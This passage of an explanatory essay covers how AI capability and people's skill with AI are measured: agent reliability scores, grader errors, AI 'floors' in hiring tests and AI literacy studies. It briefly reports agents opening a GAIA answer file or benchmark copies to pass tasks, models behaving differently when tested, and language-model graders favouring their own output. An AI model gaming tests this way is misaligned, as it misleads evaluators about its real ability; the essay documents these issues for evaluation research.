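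Suppose a model solves 90% of the questions at level 2, half of those at level 3 and 15% at level 4. Its ability on that scale is 3. The calculation doesn't use any other model's results, so the figure stays at 3 even if better models appear next year. This is also close to what the dispositional account requires, since the tester rates the questions' demands without looking at which models passed.

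Zhou and colleagues applied the scales to 63 tasks and profiled 15 language models. The ratings predicted which questions a model would get right more accurately than predictors trained directly on the text of the questions, particularly on unfamiliar tasks and benchmarks. Predicting where a model will fail is better evidence for a capability than finding a correlation among scores.

People wrote the rubrics behind the ratings, and what people consider demanding may not be what makes a question hard for a language model. Replacing the model that applies the rubrics could also shift the scale. And we can't tell from an ability of 3 whether the model solves the same half of the level 3 questions every time or a different half on each attempt.

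### Repeating the same task

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this sort of stability in AI agents. An agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a booking system, so that it can act as well as answer. They ran agents built on 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, many of which require browsing the web. In τ-bench, the agent handles customer service for an airline, in 26 tasks that auditors had checked for mistakes.

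Each agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions. If $\hat{p}$ is the share of attempts that succeeded, the outcome consistency for that task is

$$C = (2\hat{p} - 1)^2$$

An agent that always succeeds or always fails on a task gets a score of 1. Four successes in five attempts give 0.36, and three in five give 0.04. The researchers averaged these scores over all tasks. They also compared the actions an agent took on different attempts, and how much time and money it spent.

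Robustness was measured by changing one thing at a time and dividing the new accuracy by the original accuracy, with the ratio capped at 1. The three changes were rewording each task in five ways that kept its meaning, making tools fail at random with a probability of 20%, and altering details such as date formats and the names of data fields.

Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* publishes the scores, averaged over the two benchmarks:

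| Measure | Lowest of 15 agents | Highest of 15 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16.7% | 80.0% |
| Same outcome on each attempt | 0.55 | 0.87 |
| Same kinds of action | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Same order of actions | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| Robustness to reworded tasks | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Robustness to tool failures | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Robustness to changed formats | 0.82 | 1.00 |

Agents mostly coped with broken tools but were more sensitive to wording. The score of 0.76 means that rewording lowered one agent's accuracy by about a quarter. Rabanser and colleagues also found that accuracy rose steadily over two years of releases while overall reliability improved only slightly, and that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The newest models they tested, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, already have successors, which may do better.

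Consistency is easy to mistake for competence. The agent with the lowest accuracy, 16.7%, had an outcome consistency of 0.80, higher than that of most other agents, because it repeatedly failed the same tasks. The agent with the lowest consistency had an accuracy of about 50%.

The formula partly explains this. An agent that is right 80% of the time cannot score below 0.36 on average, while one that is right half the time can score 0, even though Rabanser and colleagues describe their measures as independent of accuracy. Using only five attempts also biases scores upward. An agent whose every attempt was a coin toss would average 0.2, since four or five of its results would sometimes match by luck.

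The robustness scores compare averages, which can hide changes on individual tasks. If rewording makes an agent fail ten tasks it used to solve and solve ten it used to fail, its score is a perfect 1.00. So a high score is evidence that the agent's average performance is stable, but weaker evidence that a particular user can rephrase a particular request without making the agent fail.

Consistency also varies with the kind of task. Princeton's *Agent* entry for GPT-5.5 gives an overall consistency of 0.84 on the airline tasks and 0.61 on GAIA. A customer service agent has a limited set of actions, while an agent on the open web has many more to choose from. Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives the model a score of 1.00 for robustness to rewording, and a firm that tested it only on tasks like these might conclude that wording no longer affects its performance.

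The first published version of the consistency formula contained a statistical error that gave a score of 0 to every task on which the five results were not all the same. This made agents look much less consistent than they were. An agent that succeeded four times out of five, for example, got 0 instead of 0.36. The Princeton researchers corrected the error after four readers pointed it out.

### Ten tasks, one average

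When an average falls, the system may have lost the ability to do some tasks, or it may do the same tasks less dependably. Lia and Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, illustrate the difference with an invented model that attempts ten tasks four times each. At first it solves nine tasks on every attempt and never solves the tenth, so it succeeds on 36 of 40 attempts, or 90%. Conditions then get harder and it succeeds on 24 attempts, or 60%. That could happen in several ways:

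| | Average | Tasks solved every time | Tasks solved at least once | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 90% | 9 | 9 | 1.00 |
| After, lost capability | 60% | 6 | 6 | 1.00 |
| After, lost consistency | 60% | 0 | 9 | 0.25 |
| After, some of each | 60% | 3 | 8 | 0.55 |

The last column applies the formula from Rabanser and colleagues. In the second row, the model can no longer do three of the nine tasks but is completely reliable on the other six. In the third, it can still do all nine, but none of them reliably. Someone who can check the result and try again would much prefer the third row. For an agent that issues refunds unsupervised, the second is better, because its owner can find out which tasks it fails and stop assigning them.

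Lia and Dipta applied the same distinction to 13 real models on 618 tasks in a simulated set of phone and shopping apps. Each model attempted every task four times in a clean environment and four times in one with obstacles, such as a message from a third party that contradicted the user. With obstacles, GPT-5.6 sol's average success rate fell from 92.5% to 29.5%. The share of tasks it solved at least once fell from 96.1% to 44.0%, so retrying would not have recovered most of the lost tasks. It also became less consistent, as the gap between the share of tasks it solved at least once and the share it solved every time grew from 9 to 27 points.

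All 13 models lost more capability than consistency by this measure. But four failures don't prove that a model cannot do a task. A model with a 20% chance of success on each attempt will fail all four about 41% of the time. Some of the apparent loss of capability is therefore probably a lower chance of success, and with more attempts, some tasks would have counted as lost consistency instead.

Whether "lost capability" is the right term depends on the conditions the claim specifies. Each model was the same in both environments, so it kept its capability to do the tasks in a clean environment and never had the capability to do as many with the obstacles present.

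### Prompts, graders and new versions

A score also depends on the wording of the prompt, the grader and the version of the model. An agent that scores 60% with one wording and has a robustness of 0.80 would score 48% on the reworded tasks. Readers can't tell this from a report that gives only the 60%. Studies cited by Kearns found that changing the names in arithmetic problems can also change results, even though the arithmetic stays the same.

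Graders also make mistakes, and these don't simply average out. Suppose an automated grader accepts 95% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. A model that is right 60% of the time will score 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 10% = 61%, which is close to its true accuracy. A model that is right 80% of the time will score 78%, so the grader shrinks a real gap of 20 points to 17. If the testers switch to a more lenient grader that accepts 30% of wrong answers, the first model's score rises to 69%, an apparent improvement of eight points even though the model hasn't changed.

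Answer keys can also be wrong. An audit found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in the original τ-bench, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. Leaving out the faulty tasks considerably improved both accuracy and the match between the agents' stated confidence and their results. The match improved because an agent that confidently gives a right answer looks overconfident if the key is wrong. The researchers used a language model to judge whether agents broke rules, and they list this as a limitation of the study.

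Agents can sometimes pass a task without doing it. While preparing the final version of the study, Princeton's researchers found that agents working on the GAIA benchmark could open a file containing the correct answers. Agents had also visited websites that host copies of the benchmark. The researchers blocked both routes and fixed faults that had made some tasks impossible, such as a missing component for reading spreadsheets. Before these fixes, GAIA could overstate an agent's capability on some tasks and understate it on others.

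Another problem is that a model can change while its product name stays the same. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) asked the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 whether various numbers were prime. Accuracy fell from 84% to 51%, partly because the June version less often followed an instruction to reason step by step. The prompt suited the March version better, so it is hard to say how much of the 33-point drop was lost capability.

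Those two versions had dates attached, so the researchers could compare them. A customer who uses a product through its ordinary website may get a new model, new hidden instructions or new tools without notice. The customer could run a set of private test questions every month, much as Rabanser and colleagues recommend retesting agents at regular intervals. A drop in the score would show that something had changed, though not which part. The questions need to stay private because a model trained on them may reproduce memorized answers.

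Scores can also understate what a model can do if the tester prompts it badly or the model behaves differently when tested.

### Benchmark scores and real work

Most of these checks compare one test with another. A company could instead give two models tasks from its staff's work and grade the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees. Suppose one model averages 80% and the other 60%, although the two roughly tie on an index that combines many benchmarks into one number.

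A gap like this wouldn't be very surprising. In Zhu's data, the average of eleven benchmarks predicted the hidden economic benchmark with a typical error of 0.47 standard deviations. If errors are independent between models, two models with the same average would typically differ by about two thirds of a standard deviation on the hidden benchmark. That benchmark came from the same leaderboard as the other eleven, and real work presumably resembles them less.

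The index can still help separate strong models from weak ones, because those differences are much larger than the errors. It is a poor guide for choosing between two leading models, which is the decision buyers most often face. The company's own comparison would also have limits, since a firm that does different work might find a smaller gap or the opposite order.

On a research task, a model might reuse existing ideas, rely on its first attempt or miss the most important findings. A benchmark question usually has one right answer and comes with everything needed to find it, so it gives a model little opportunity to make these mistakes.

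Replacing the human graders with a language model would bring another risk. Language models can favour their own output when grading, so the model could give a high mark to work that the company's staff would have marked down.

### What fixed weights guarantee

A pinned model keeps the same weights, the parameters it has when training ends, so it cannot forget what it learned or improve with practice, except within a single conversation. If its score changes between March and June, a tester can rule out a change in the weights.

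A model with fixed weights can still give different answers to the same question. Language models normally choose each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. Rabanser and colleagues set it to zero wherever they could, and the results still varied. The setting wasn't available for the reasoning models, so those ran as their providers had configured them. Computers round numbers as they calculate, and the result can depend on the order of the additions, which depends on how busy the server is. If two words are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model chooses, and an agent may then go to a different website and end with a different result. When a person works with such a model, this randomness becomes one source of error in the person's score.

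The weights are also only part of an agent. Its instructions, its tools, the program that connects them, and the websites and databases it uses can all change while the weights stay the same. GPT-5.6 sol lost 63 points when its surroundings changed.

How much a score moves by chance depends on how consistent the system is. Suppose a pinned agent has an 80% chance of success on each of 100 tasks. Its score will vary between runs with a standard deviation of 4 points, so 83% in March and 76% in June would be unremarkable. If instead it always solves the same 80 tasks and always fails the other 20, it will score exactly 80% both times, and even a one-point change would mean something around the model had changed.

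## Separating the person's contribution from the AI's

A worker who pastes every task into an assistant gets the assistant's score, whether she is an expert or a beginner. A tester can learn something about her from a good joint score only if he knows how well the AI would have done alone.

### The AI floor

Peh and colleagues start from what a candidate can do with little effort and none of the skill that a task is meant to test. The candidate could paste the whole task into an AI and return the reply unchanged, paste the task in pieces, relay each new message to the AI as it arrives, or make purely mechanical edits to the reply. Reading the materials closely and catching the AI's mistakes doesn't count as a low-effort strategy, because it is the skill being tested.

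The AI floor, $c$, is the success rate of the best of these strategies for one task and one fixed model version. If pasting everything at once succeeds 30% of the time and pasting in pieces succeeds 50% of the time, $c$ is 0.5.

To get from the floor to a person's score, Peh and colleagues make an assumption that they call "knowledge or fallback". A candidate who can do the human part of the task passes. One who can't do it falls back on the best low-effort strategy and passes with probability $c$. If $F$ is the chance that the candidate can do the human part, the chance of passing is

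$$P = F + (1 - F)c = c + (1 - c)F$$

Psychometricians have long used this formula for multiple-choice questions, where $c$ is roughly the chance of guessing correctly, or about 25% with four options. An AI floor can be anywhere from 0 to 1, depending on how well the model can do the task.

Two workers with $F = 0.2$ and $F = 0.8$ would score 20% and 80% if the AI alone never passed, and 92% and 98% if it passed 90% of the time. Their difference in skill is the same in both cases, but the gap between their scores shrinks from 60 percentage points to 6. On a test of 20 such tasks, the weaker worker would do at least as well as the stronger one about 32% of the time in the second case, but almost never in the first.

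Statisticians measure this loss with Fisher information, which is higher when results distinguish better between people of nearly equal ability. For a single task it is the squared slope of the curve divided by $P(1 - P)$. A floor multiplies the slope by $(1 - c)$, and it also changes $P$. Working through the algebra, the share of the original information that remains is

$$\frac{(1 - c)F}{P} = 1 - \frac{c}{P}$$

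When ability equals the task's difficulty, $F$ is one half and this becomes $(1 - c)/(1 + c)$. Reaching the same precision then multiplies the number of tasks needed by the inverse, $(1 + c)/(1 - c)$.

| AI floor | Score if $F = 0.2$ | Score if $F = 0.8$ | Information retained at the task's difficulty | Tasks needed to replace one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 80% | 100% | 1 |
| 0.10 | 28% | 82% | 82% | 1.2 |
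| 0.25 | 40% | 85% | 60% | 1.7 |
| 0.50 | 60% | 90% | 33% | 3 |
| 0.90 | 92% | 98% | 5% | 19 |

The loss is greatest for weaker workers, whom an employer may most want to identify. With a floor of 0.5, a task retains 44% of its information about the stronger worker but only 17% about the weaker one, because most of the weaker worker's passes come from the AI.

### Steady scores, changing skill

The 85% from the office test could come from a worker with $F = 0.8$ and an assistant with a floor of 0.25, or from a worker with $F = 0.25$ and an assistant with a floor of 0.8. If the firm upgrades its assistant while the worker's skill declines, she could go from the first situation to the second without her score changing. An employer who looked only at the scores would conclude that her ability was stable.

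A rising floor can also make a stable skill look unstable. Suppose people whose values of $F$ average 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.2, take a test of 50 tasks. With no floor, the reliability is about 0.9. With a floor of 0.9, the standard deviation of their true scores shrinks to 2 percentage points, while that of chance error is about 3, so reliability falls to about 0.3. Scores from March and June would then correlate at only about 0.3 even if nobody's skill had changed. The averages would stay high and steady while people's ranks moved around, and we couldn't tell from either pattern whether their skill had changed.

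Hume's *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* describes how this problem arose in a hiring test at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Candidates had four hours to speed up a program for a simulated computer chip, and they could use AI. About 1,000 people took the test over a year and a half, and it helped Anthropic hire most of its performance engineers. By May 2025, more than half of the candidates would have done better by leaving the whole job to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude Opus 4 then produced a better solution than almost any human had within the time limit.

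Hume found the point at which Opus 4 began to struggle and started a new two-hour version of the test from there. The new version worked for several months, until Claude Opus 4.5 matched the best result that any human had achieved in two hours. That person had used Claude heavily. Anthropic could no longer tell its best candidates' work from the model's.

The third version uses puzzles with a tiny and very unusual set of programming instructions, and Opus 4.5 failed the first one that Hume tried on it. Early scores matched the quality of candidates' past work, but the puzzles resemble the job less than the original test did. Hume writes that "realism may be a luxury we no longer have". Lowering the floor can therefore mean leaving out part of the skill that the employer cares about. Several stronger models have also come out since Opus 4.5, so the floor may no longer be low.

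### People who do worse than the AI

People often do worse than $c$, the lowest chance of success the formula allows. In the medical experiment, users got far fewer conditions right than the models did alone. In the lie-detection experiment in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), people who saw the predictions of a model that was right 90% of the time were right only 76% of the time, though they could have scored 90% by always agreeing with it.

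*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises a meta-analysis of 106 experiments. When the AI was better than the person, the two together did about half a standard deviation worse than the AI alone. On average, people with AI still did better than people without it.

A task with a high floor can therefore still identify people who make good output worse. The formula doesn't account for them, because it treats every failure as a failure of the fallback strategy. Peh and colleagues acknowledge that real candidates mix strategies and sometimes fail tasks they could do. Their checking tasks partly allow for this, since candidates have to correct the errors in a draft and leave the true statements alone. Someone who rewrites all ten statements therefore fails, even though they catch every error.

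A skilled worker may paste a task into the assistant and copy its answer because she knows from experience that it handles that kind of task reliably. Her copied answer looks exactly like a beginner's, so, contrary to the assumption, copying does not necessarily show a lack of skill.

How much this matters depends on how often people copy the AI's output. *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 250,000 conversations on Claude's website. Users took the output unchanged in 21% of conversations about trivial private tasks and in 13% of those with high stakes. Most often they substantially reworked it. A language model classified the conversations without access to edits people made after leaving the chat, so the true rates of copying may be lower.

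People seem to copy more when somebody else sets the task. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 1,501 UK adults had to edit AI-written paragraphs to reflect their own opinions but changed them only 23% of the time. Some of the unchanged paragraphs may already have been accurate. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 61% of participants with access to AI reported using it mainly to get answers directly. Job applicants have more to lose than paid study participants and may take more care, but test designers should still expect a good deal of copying.

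### Measuring the floor before anyone takes the test

Testers normally estimate the guessing rate of a multiple-choice question from candidates' answers. They can estimate an AI floor before any candidate answers, because they can do the copying themselves. In Peh and colleagues' Copy & Paste Test, the tester runs low-effort strategies many times on the pinned model and marks the results as if candidates had submitted them.

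A few failures prove little. If the true floor were 0.45, five runs in a row would still fail about 5% of the time, so five failures show only that the floor is probably below 0.45. Ten failures bring the limit down to 0.26. For a highest acceptable floor $\tau$ and 95% confidence, the number of runs needed without a single pass is

$$n \geq \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1 - \tau)}$$

Showing that the floor is below 0.10 takes 29 runs without a pass, and showing that it is below 0.05 takes 59. A single pass weakens the conclusion considerably. If one of ten runs passes, the floor could be as high as 0.39.

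The tester has to try every low-effort strategy a candidate might plausibly think of, since the floor depends on the best one. With several strategies, the tester is more likely to miss a high floor by chance, so each one needs more runs. For three strategies and a limit of 0.10, each would need 39 runs without a pass. The tester also has to check that a careful user can get full marks, because an impossible task also has a floor of zero.

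All of this applies to one model with one set of instructions. If either changes, the tester has to measure every floor again, drop the tasks that no longer qualify, and link the new scores to the old ones. Rewording a task also requires new runs, even if people would find both versions equally hard. If candidates bring their own assistants, there is no single floor, and the tester would have to plan for the strongest assistant any of them could use.

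### Designing tasks the AI can't finish alone

Examiners faced a milder version of this problem with earlier tools. A book supplies facts, so open-book exams had to ask students to apply them. When students began using calculators in exams, the US National Assessment of Educational Progress began to classify its mathematics questions by whether a calculator made a difference. But a student with a calculator still has to decide what to calculate, while an AI assistant can often find the facts, apply them and write up the answer.

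Examiners have also tested people working with partners that act on their own. In its 2015 test of collaborative problem solving, PISA gave students computer partners that followed a script, so every student taking a task worked with the same partner. Scripting an AI assistant would remove the natural mistakes that a person working with one has to handle. Peh and colleagues therefore fix the model version but leave its responses unscripted, and look for tasks with a low floor. They distinguish three types of these tasks by what keeps the floor low.

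**Structural items** require information that arrives late or an action beyond copying and pasting. For example, after the candidate has pasted a customer's request into the assistant, the customer might send a message that changes it. A candidate who pastes only once can't pass, however good the model is. A candidate who relays the new message might pass, so the task stops that strategy only if the AI handles the message badly. With an agent that reads the inbox itself, the candidate wouldn't even need to relay the message.

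**Habit-based items** rely on a mistake that the model tends to make and that a careful person would correct. If the model makes the mistake in 8 runs out of 10, someone who copies its output unchanged will score about 0.2 on average, which is the item's floor. A new version of the model without that habit could suddenly raise the floor to nearly 1, and so could a mechanical edit that removes the mistake.

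**Residue items** are short questions that candidates answer about their own work after submitting it, without access to the AI. An answer is right if it accurately describes the work, even when the work is wrong. This distinguishes submitting bad work from not knowing what one submitted. Peh and colleagues cite a study of programming students in which about a third struggled to explain their own code, including many whose code had passed every test.

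Because the AI is absent during a residue item, a better model does not directly raise the item's floor. But a candidate who pasted the task into the AI and read the reply carefully could answer the questions without having improved the work. The questions may also favour fluent readers and writers, a possibility that Peh and colleagues say still needs to be studied.

### What the simulations found

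Peh and colleagues tried their method in October 2026 while designing a test called the SIAA Standard. They saved about 700 runs of low-effort strategies, mostly pasting a task whole or in pieces.

The pinned model handled many of the usual ways of making a task harder. When two figures in the materials conflicted, it identified the conflict in all ten runs. It also corrected every error in a draft when it had the source. An agent left to work through customer messages overnight made no refunds or wrong cancellations and ignored fake instructions, even when its own instructions were only one line long. A test of delegation can't penalise a person for careless instructions if the agent behaves safely anyway.

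Hints meant for the candidate also helped the AI, by supplying reasoning that the candidate was supposed to contribute. With two such sentences in the materials, the model mostly left a decision to the person responsible for it. Without them, it recommended a course of action in 7 or 8 runs out of 10.

Habit-based floors were very unstable. Across tasks and versions, the model made the expected mistake in anywhere from 0 to 10 of 10 runs. On one task, the designers added six facts to fill gaps in the materials. This didn't change what a person had to do, but when the designers pasted the task whole, the mistake rate fell from 9 in 10 to 4 in 10. That raises the floor from about 0.1 to about 0.6 and cuts the information retained at the task's difficulty from 82% to 25%. Chance may explain part of the change, since each version had only ten runs, but a tester who relied on the first measurement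 could have been badly wrong.

Whether a question met the standard also depended heavily on the choice of strategy. Ten of the 16 questions met it against plain copying, based on the work alone. When Peh and colleagues used the strongest strategies they could construct, only three of those ten, two structural items and one checking task, still met it in every condition. Another three met it only against candidates who paste once. The remaining four had to rely on questions with the AI switched off.

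In a later check of the grading rules, Peh and colleagues graded 155 plain-copying runs on 12 questions, and one reached the passing standard. That puts the average floor across questions below 1%, but the floor for a single question could be higher. If each question had about 13 runs, even one that no copier passed could have a floor of up to about 20%. Plain copying was also not the strongest strategy. The result also depends on the pass mark. Another 85 runs reached the basic level, which Peh and colleagues describe as correct and safe but copied, so more than half of the runs would have passed if that level had been enough.

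All the evidence comes from one model and simulated candidates. The team revised the questions against that same model until they passed, so the final rates are optimistic, and an AI assistant marked the copying runs. The simulated candidates also didn't behave much like careless people, since an AI told to play a candidate who shares too much private information mostly stayed careful. New questions get only five copying runs, which is enough to catch tasks that the AI easily does alone but not enough to show that a floor is low.

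Peh and colleagues work for the Straits Institute for Applied AI, which is developing the test commercially, and they keep its questions secret. However, their most useful findings are inconvenient for them, because they show how easily a question can seem safe against copying when it isn't. The formula doesn't depend on their data, but we don't yet know whether real candidates follow it.

### Asking people instead

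A questionnaire avoids the AI floor because it involves no task, but people's ratings of their own skill are poor evidence of that skill. *Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026) pooled three studies in which the same people rated their AI literacy and took a test of it. The average correlation between ratings and test scores was .055 (interval −.047 to .156). The exact number is uncertain because all three studies came from one research programme, and the one with 77% of the weight has an unexplained inconsistency in its figures.

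Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) found a similar result in *How to Assess AI Literacy*. They had 288 teachers in Taiwan rate themselves and take a test covering the same areas. Correlations between parts of the two measures ranged from .07 to .24, and some groups overestimated themselves while others underestimated themselves. No single correction would therefore turn self-ratings into test scores.

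Using AI may make self-assessment harder, because people have to separate their own contribution from the AI's. Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, had 246 people solve 20 logic problems from a law school admission test with AI. According to Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, people did better with ChatGPT but all overestimated how well they had done.

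Questions about specific habits may work better than ratings of general skill. Verí describes a 13-item questionnaire about how people check AI output. People who scored higher judged claims more accurately in a fact-checking task that used a GPT model. Self-ratings are the right measure for a manager who wants to know how confident staff feel.

Knowledge tests measure whether people understand how AI works and when to trust it. *GLAT* (2024), a 20-question test of this kind, predicted how well 83 students would interpret charts with a chatbot's help. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with a result 0.22 standard deviations better. Self-rated skill with ChatGPT had no significant effect (−0.16). General skill at reading charts predicted the results better than either, at 0.32, so a good result is again only weak evidence of skill with AI. The study didn't measure how well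 the chatbot would have done alone. If it would have done well, all of these relationships would have been weakened, because even less skilled students could have relied on it.

Bogart, Warrier and colleagues (2025), in *AI Literacy Assessment Revisited*, found that a general AI knowledge test did not broadly predict how trainees in a US Navy robotics course did on practical tasks. Scores on multiple-choice questions about realistic situations, such as how vague maintenance reports would affect a model that predicts landing-gear failures, correlated strongly with performance on some of those tasks. Each group had only 13 trainees, so the result is a reason to try such questions but doesn't prove that they work.

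Knowledge tests also go out of date. Bogart and colleagues removed a question that, in effect, gave a mark for believing that people can recognise an AI by making ironic remarks, which it would supposedly fail to understand. Someone who learned that rule years ago and never updated it would still have got the mark.

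## Testing whether skill with AI is a distinct ability

If the people who do best with an AI assistant are also the people who do best without one, employers don't need a separate test of AI skill, because an ordinary test of knowledge or reasoning would pick the same candidates. Riedl and Weidmann tested this by estimating each person's ability to work alone and their ability to work with AI, and found that the two are related but distinct.

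### Two abilities from one sitting

Their data came from ChatBench and consisted of 11,008 answers by 667 people to 396 multiple-choice questions. Chang and colleagues randomly assigned each participant to one subject (maths, physics or moral reasoning) and one chatbot (GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8B). Participants answered three questions alone and then nine others with the chatbot. Half the participants also had to answer each of the nine themselves before opening the chat. The task took about 25 minutes and paid $5, plus 10 cents per correct answer. Participants couldn't copy and paste the questions, so they had to type their own messages.

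Riedl and Weidmann use an item response model in which every question has the same slope. For person $i$ and question $j$, the log-odds of a correct answer are

$$\ln\frac{P_{ij}}{1-P_{ij}} = \begin{cases} \theta_i - \beta_j & \text{alone} \\ \kappa_i - (\beta_j + \gamma_j) & \text{with AI} \end{cases}$$

Here $\theta$ is unassisted ability, $\kappa$ (kappa) is collaborative ability, $\beta$ is the question's difficulty for people working alone, and $\gamma$ is the change in difficulty when they have AI. Someone with $\theta = 0$ who works alone has a 38% chance of correctly answering a question with $\beta = 0.5$. If the same person has $\kappa = 1$ and the question has $\gamma = -0.3$, their chance with AI is 69%.

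Although it is called "collaborative ability", $\kappa$ measures everything about a person that affects their results with AI, including how much physics they know. The person's gain from AI is $\kappa - \theta$.

We can learn very little about any one person from three solo questions. About a third of the time, someone who would get 40% of such questions right in the long run will do at least as well on three of them as someone who would get 70% right. Riedl and Weidmann reduce this problem with partial pooling, which pulls each person's estimate towards the group average when there is little data. Even so, the typical standard error of a person's $\theta$ was 0.91, larger than the standard deviation of $\theta$ across people, 0.85. They therefore make no claims about individuals, only about how the two abilities vary and relate across the group. Their finding that none of the 667 people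 had a clearly negative expected gain is also weak evidence that AI harmed nobody, because a harmful effect would be hard to detect with so few answers per person.

### One ability or two

Riedl and Weidmann tested whether the model needs two abilities per person by comparing it with a simpler model that has only one. They scored both models on answers left out of the fitting. A model scores higher if it gave higher probabilities to the answers people actually gave, and the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities estimates the expected log predictive density (ELPD). The two-ability model scored 50.9 higher, with a standard error of 10.2. A difference of five standard errors is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it is spread over thousands of answers, so the probability given to each one rose by only about 1% on average.

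If adding a second ability to a model makes it fit better, that doesn't yet establish a separate skill. Suppose people have only one ability, which matters less when a chatbot can supply the answer. A model that gives that ability the same weight with and without the chatbot will fit badly, and adding a second ability will improve the fit.

A later version of the model deals with this objection by letting the weight on $\theta$ differ when people use AI. One unit of $\theta$ added 0.46 to the log-odds of success with AI, compared with 1 alone. The model also had a second component of skill, defined to be uncorrelated with $\theta$. People one standard deviation higher on this component still had log-odds 0.65 higher with AI, which would raise a 70% chance of success to 82%. So people differ in how well they do with AI for reasons that their solo answers don't capture.

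The size of that difference depends on which estimate we use. Across the full sample, $\theta$ and $\kappa$ correlated at 0.34 (95% interval 0.15 to 0.54). Squaring the correlation gives their shared variance, about 12%, which would leave 88% of the variation in $\kappa$ unexplained by unassisted ability. In a subsample with six solo questions per person, the correlation was 0.64 (0.48 to 0.79), which would leave 59% unexplained. The second estimate is probably better, since it uses more information about what each person could do alone. Riedl and Weidmann's most cautious figure, at least 38%, comes from the upper end of the second estimate's interval.

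Even 0.64 overstates the separation if we compare it with 1, because two estimates of the same ability also correlate below 1. In the same subsample, estimates of unassisted ability from two separate rounds of solo questions correlated at 0.82 (0.61 to 0.98). Under Campbell and Fiske's approach, two supposedly different abilities should correlate less than two measurements of the same one. They do here, but the intervals overlap considerably. The two-ability model still predicted better in this subsample, by 21.0 with a standard error of 7.4. The evidence favours two abilities, though they are probably much more closely related than 0.34 suggests.

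### Questions the AI gets wrong

A high $\kappa$ might only reflect a willingness to accept the AI's answer. If so, people with a high $\kappa$ should gain only on questions the AI gets right. Riedl and Weidmann split the questions by whether the assigned model, working alone, answered correctly more than half the time. People gained 1.40 log-odds on the questions the AI could solve and 0.80 on those it could not. Their collaborative abilities on the two sets correlated at 0.80 (0.53 to 0.96). Riedl and Weidmann conclude that people use the same skill on both sets, and that it includes questioning the AI and checking its answers.

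The split has a serious weakness. It relies on a test in which the model had to answer with a single letter, without writing out any reasoning. Chang and colleagues also let the models reply freely, as they would in a chat, and the results were very different:

| Model and subject | People alone | Model alone, one letter | Model alone, free reply | People with the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, elementary maths | 78% | 74% | 99% | 90–92% |
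| GPT-4o, high school maths | 41% | 49% | 85% | 70–73% |
| Llama, elementary maths | 81% | 43% | 88% | 86–90% |
| Llama, high school maths | 45% | 30% | 64% | 62–64% |
| Llama, college maths | 40% | 30% | 41% | 46–48% |
| Llama, moral reasoning | 79% | 31% | 49% | 72–74% |

The chatbot would therefore probably have answered many of the maths questions counted as unsolvable correctly if a user had typed them in. People who accepted its answers would have gained on both sets of questions, which could by itself produce a high correlation between the two. In the two subjects where Llama got fewer than half the questions right even in free replies, people didn't do significantly better with it than alone. In one of ChatBench's pilots, 63 of the 66 answers that people changed from wrong to right matched the answer the AI had given them.

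The finding that people using GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o alone also depends on the answer format. Across all 396 questions, GPT-4o averaged 71% when it answered with a single letter and about 87% when it replied freely, while people using it averaged about 78%. So they did worse than GPT-4o would have done if they had given it the full question. Llama's users still did better than Llama alone, at about 70% against 64%.

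Other results are better evidence of a skill beyond copying. Riedl and Weidmann's later model uses the 50 free replies per question to estimate what each chatbot could do. On questions that both the person and the AI would probably have got wrong alone, people working with AI did 4.6 percentage points better (0.9 to 8.1) than they would have by always deferring to the more accurate of the two.

The conversations suggest how this could happen. Chang and colleagues looked at questions that GPT-4o almost never got right by itself but that a user answered correctly with its help. In 49% of those conversations, GPT-4o had given the user the right answer. The user's wording may have helped, although choosing only successful conversations also favours those where GPT-4o was right by luck. Conversely, on questions that GPT-4o always got right by itself but users got wrong with its help, it gave the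 right answer in only 36% of conversations. Users had often asked a slightly different question or left out information that a maths problem needed.

Users also seemed to have some sense of whether to trust themselves or the AI. Riedl and Weidmann looked at cases where only one of the two was right, and measured how often users kept their own correct answers and how often they adopted the AI's correct ones. The two rates added up to 147%. They would add up to 100% if users' choices didn't depend on who was right. For example, someone who kept their own answer 60% of the time regardless would keep 60% of their correct answers and adopt 40% of the AI's correct ones. However, Riedl and Weidmann again used the single-letter test to decide when the AI was wrong, so some users who seemed to resist a wrong answer may have been talking to a chatbot that agreed with them.

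### Advice without a conversation

For comparison, Riedl and Weidmann analysed 65,840 answers from the 1,621 people in their second dataset. Of these, 283 worked alone, while the other 1,338 could see an AI's answer and explanation but couldn't reply to it. Two tasks involved judging reviews and one involved logical reasoning. When the AI was right, people with its advice did 6 to 25 percentage points better than people working alone. When it was wrong, they did 11 to 14 points worse, and they scored below people working alone on all 23 of those questions.

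Riedl and Weidmann take the contrast with ChatBench as evidence that conversation lets people overcome the AI's mistakes. That may be true, but the two studies define a mistake differently. Everyone in the advice experiment saw a wrong answer on those 23 questions, while ChatBench users often got a right answer to a question labelled unsolvable. The people, tasks and AI systems also differed. Each person in the advice experiment worked either alone or with AI, so nobody can estimate both $\theta$ and $\kappa$ for the same person.

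### Inferring what the AI knows

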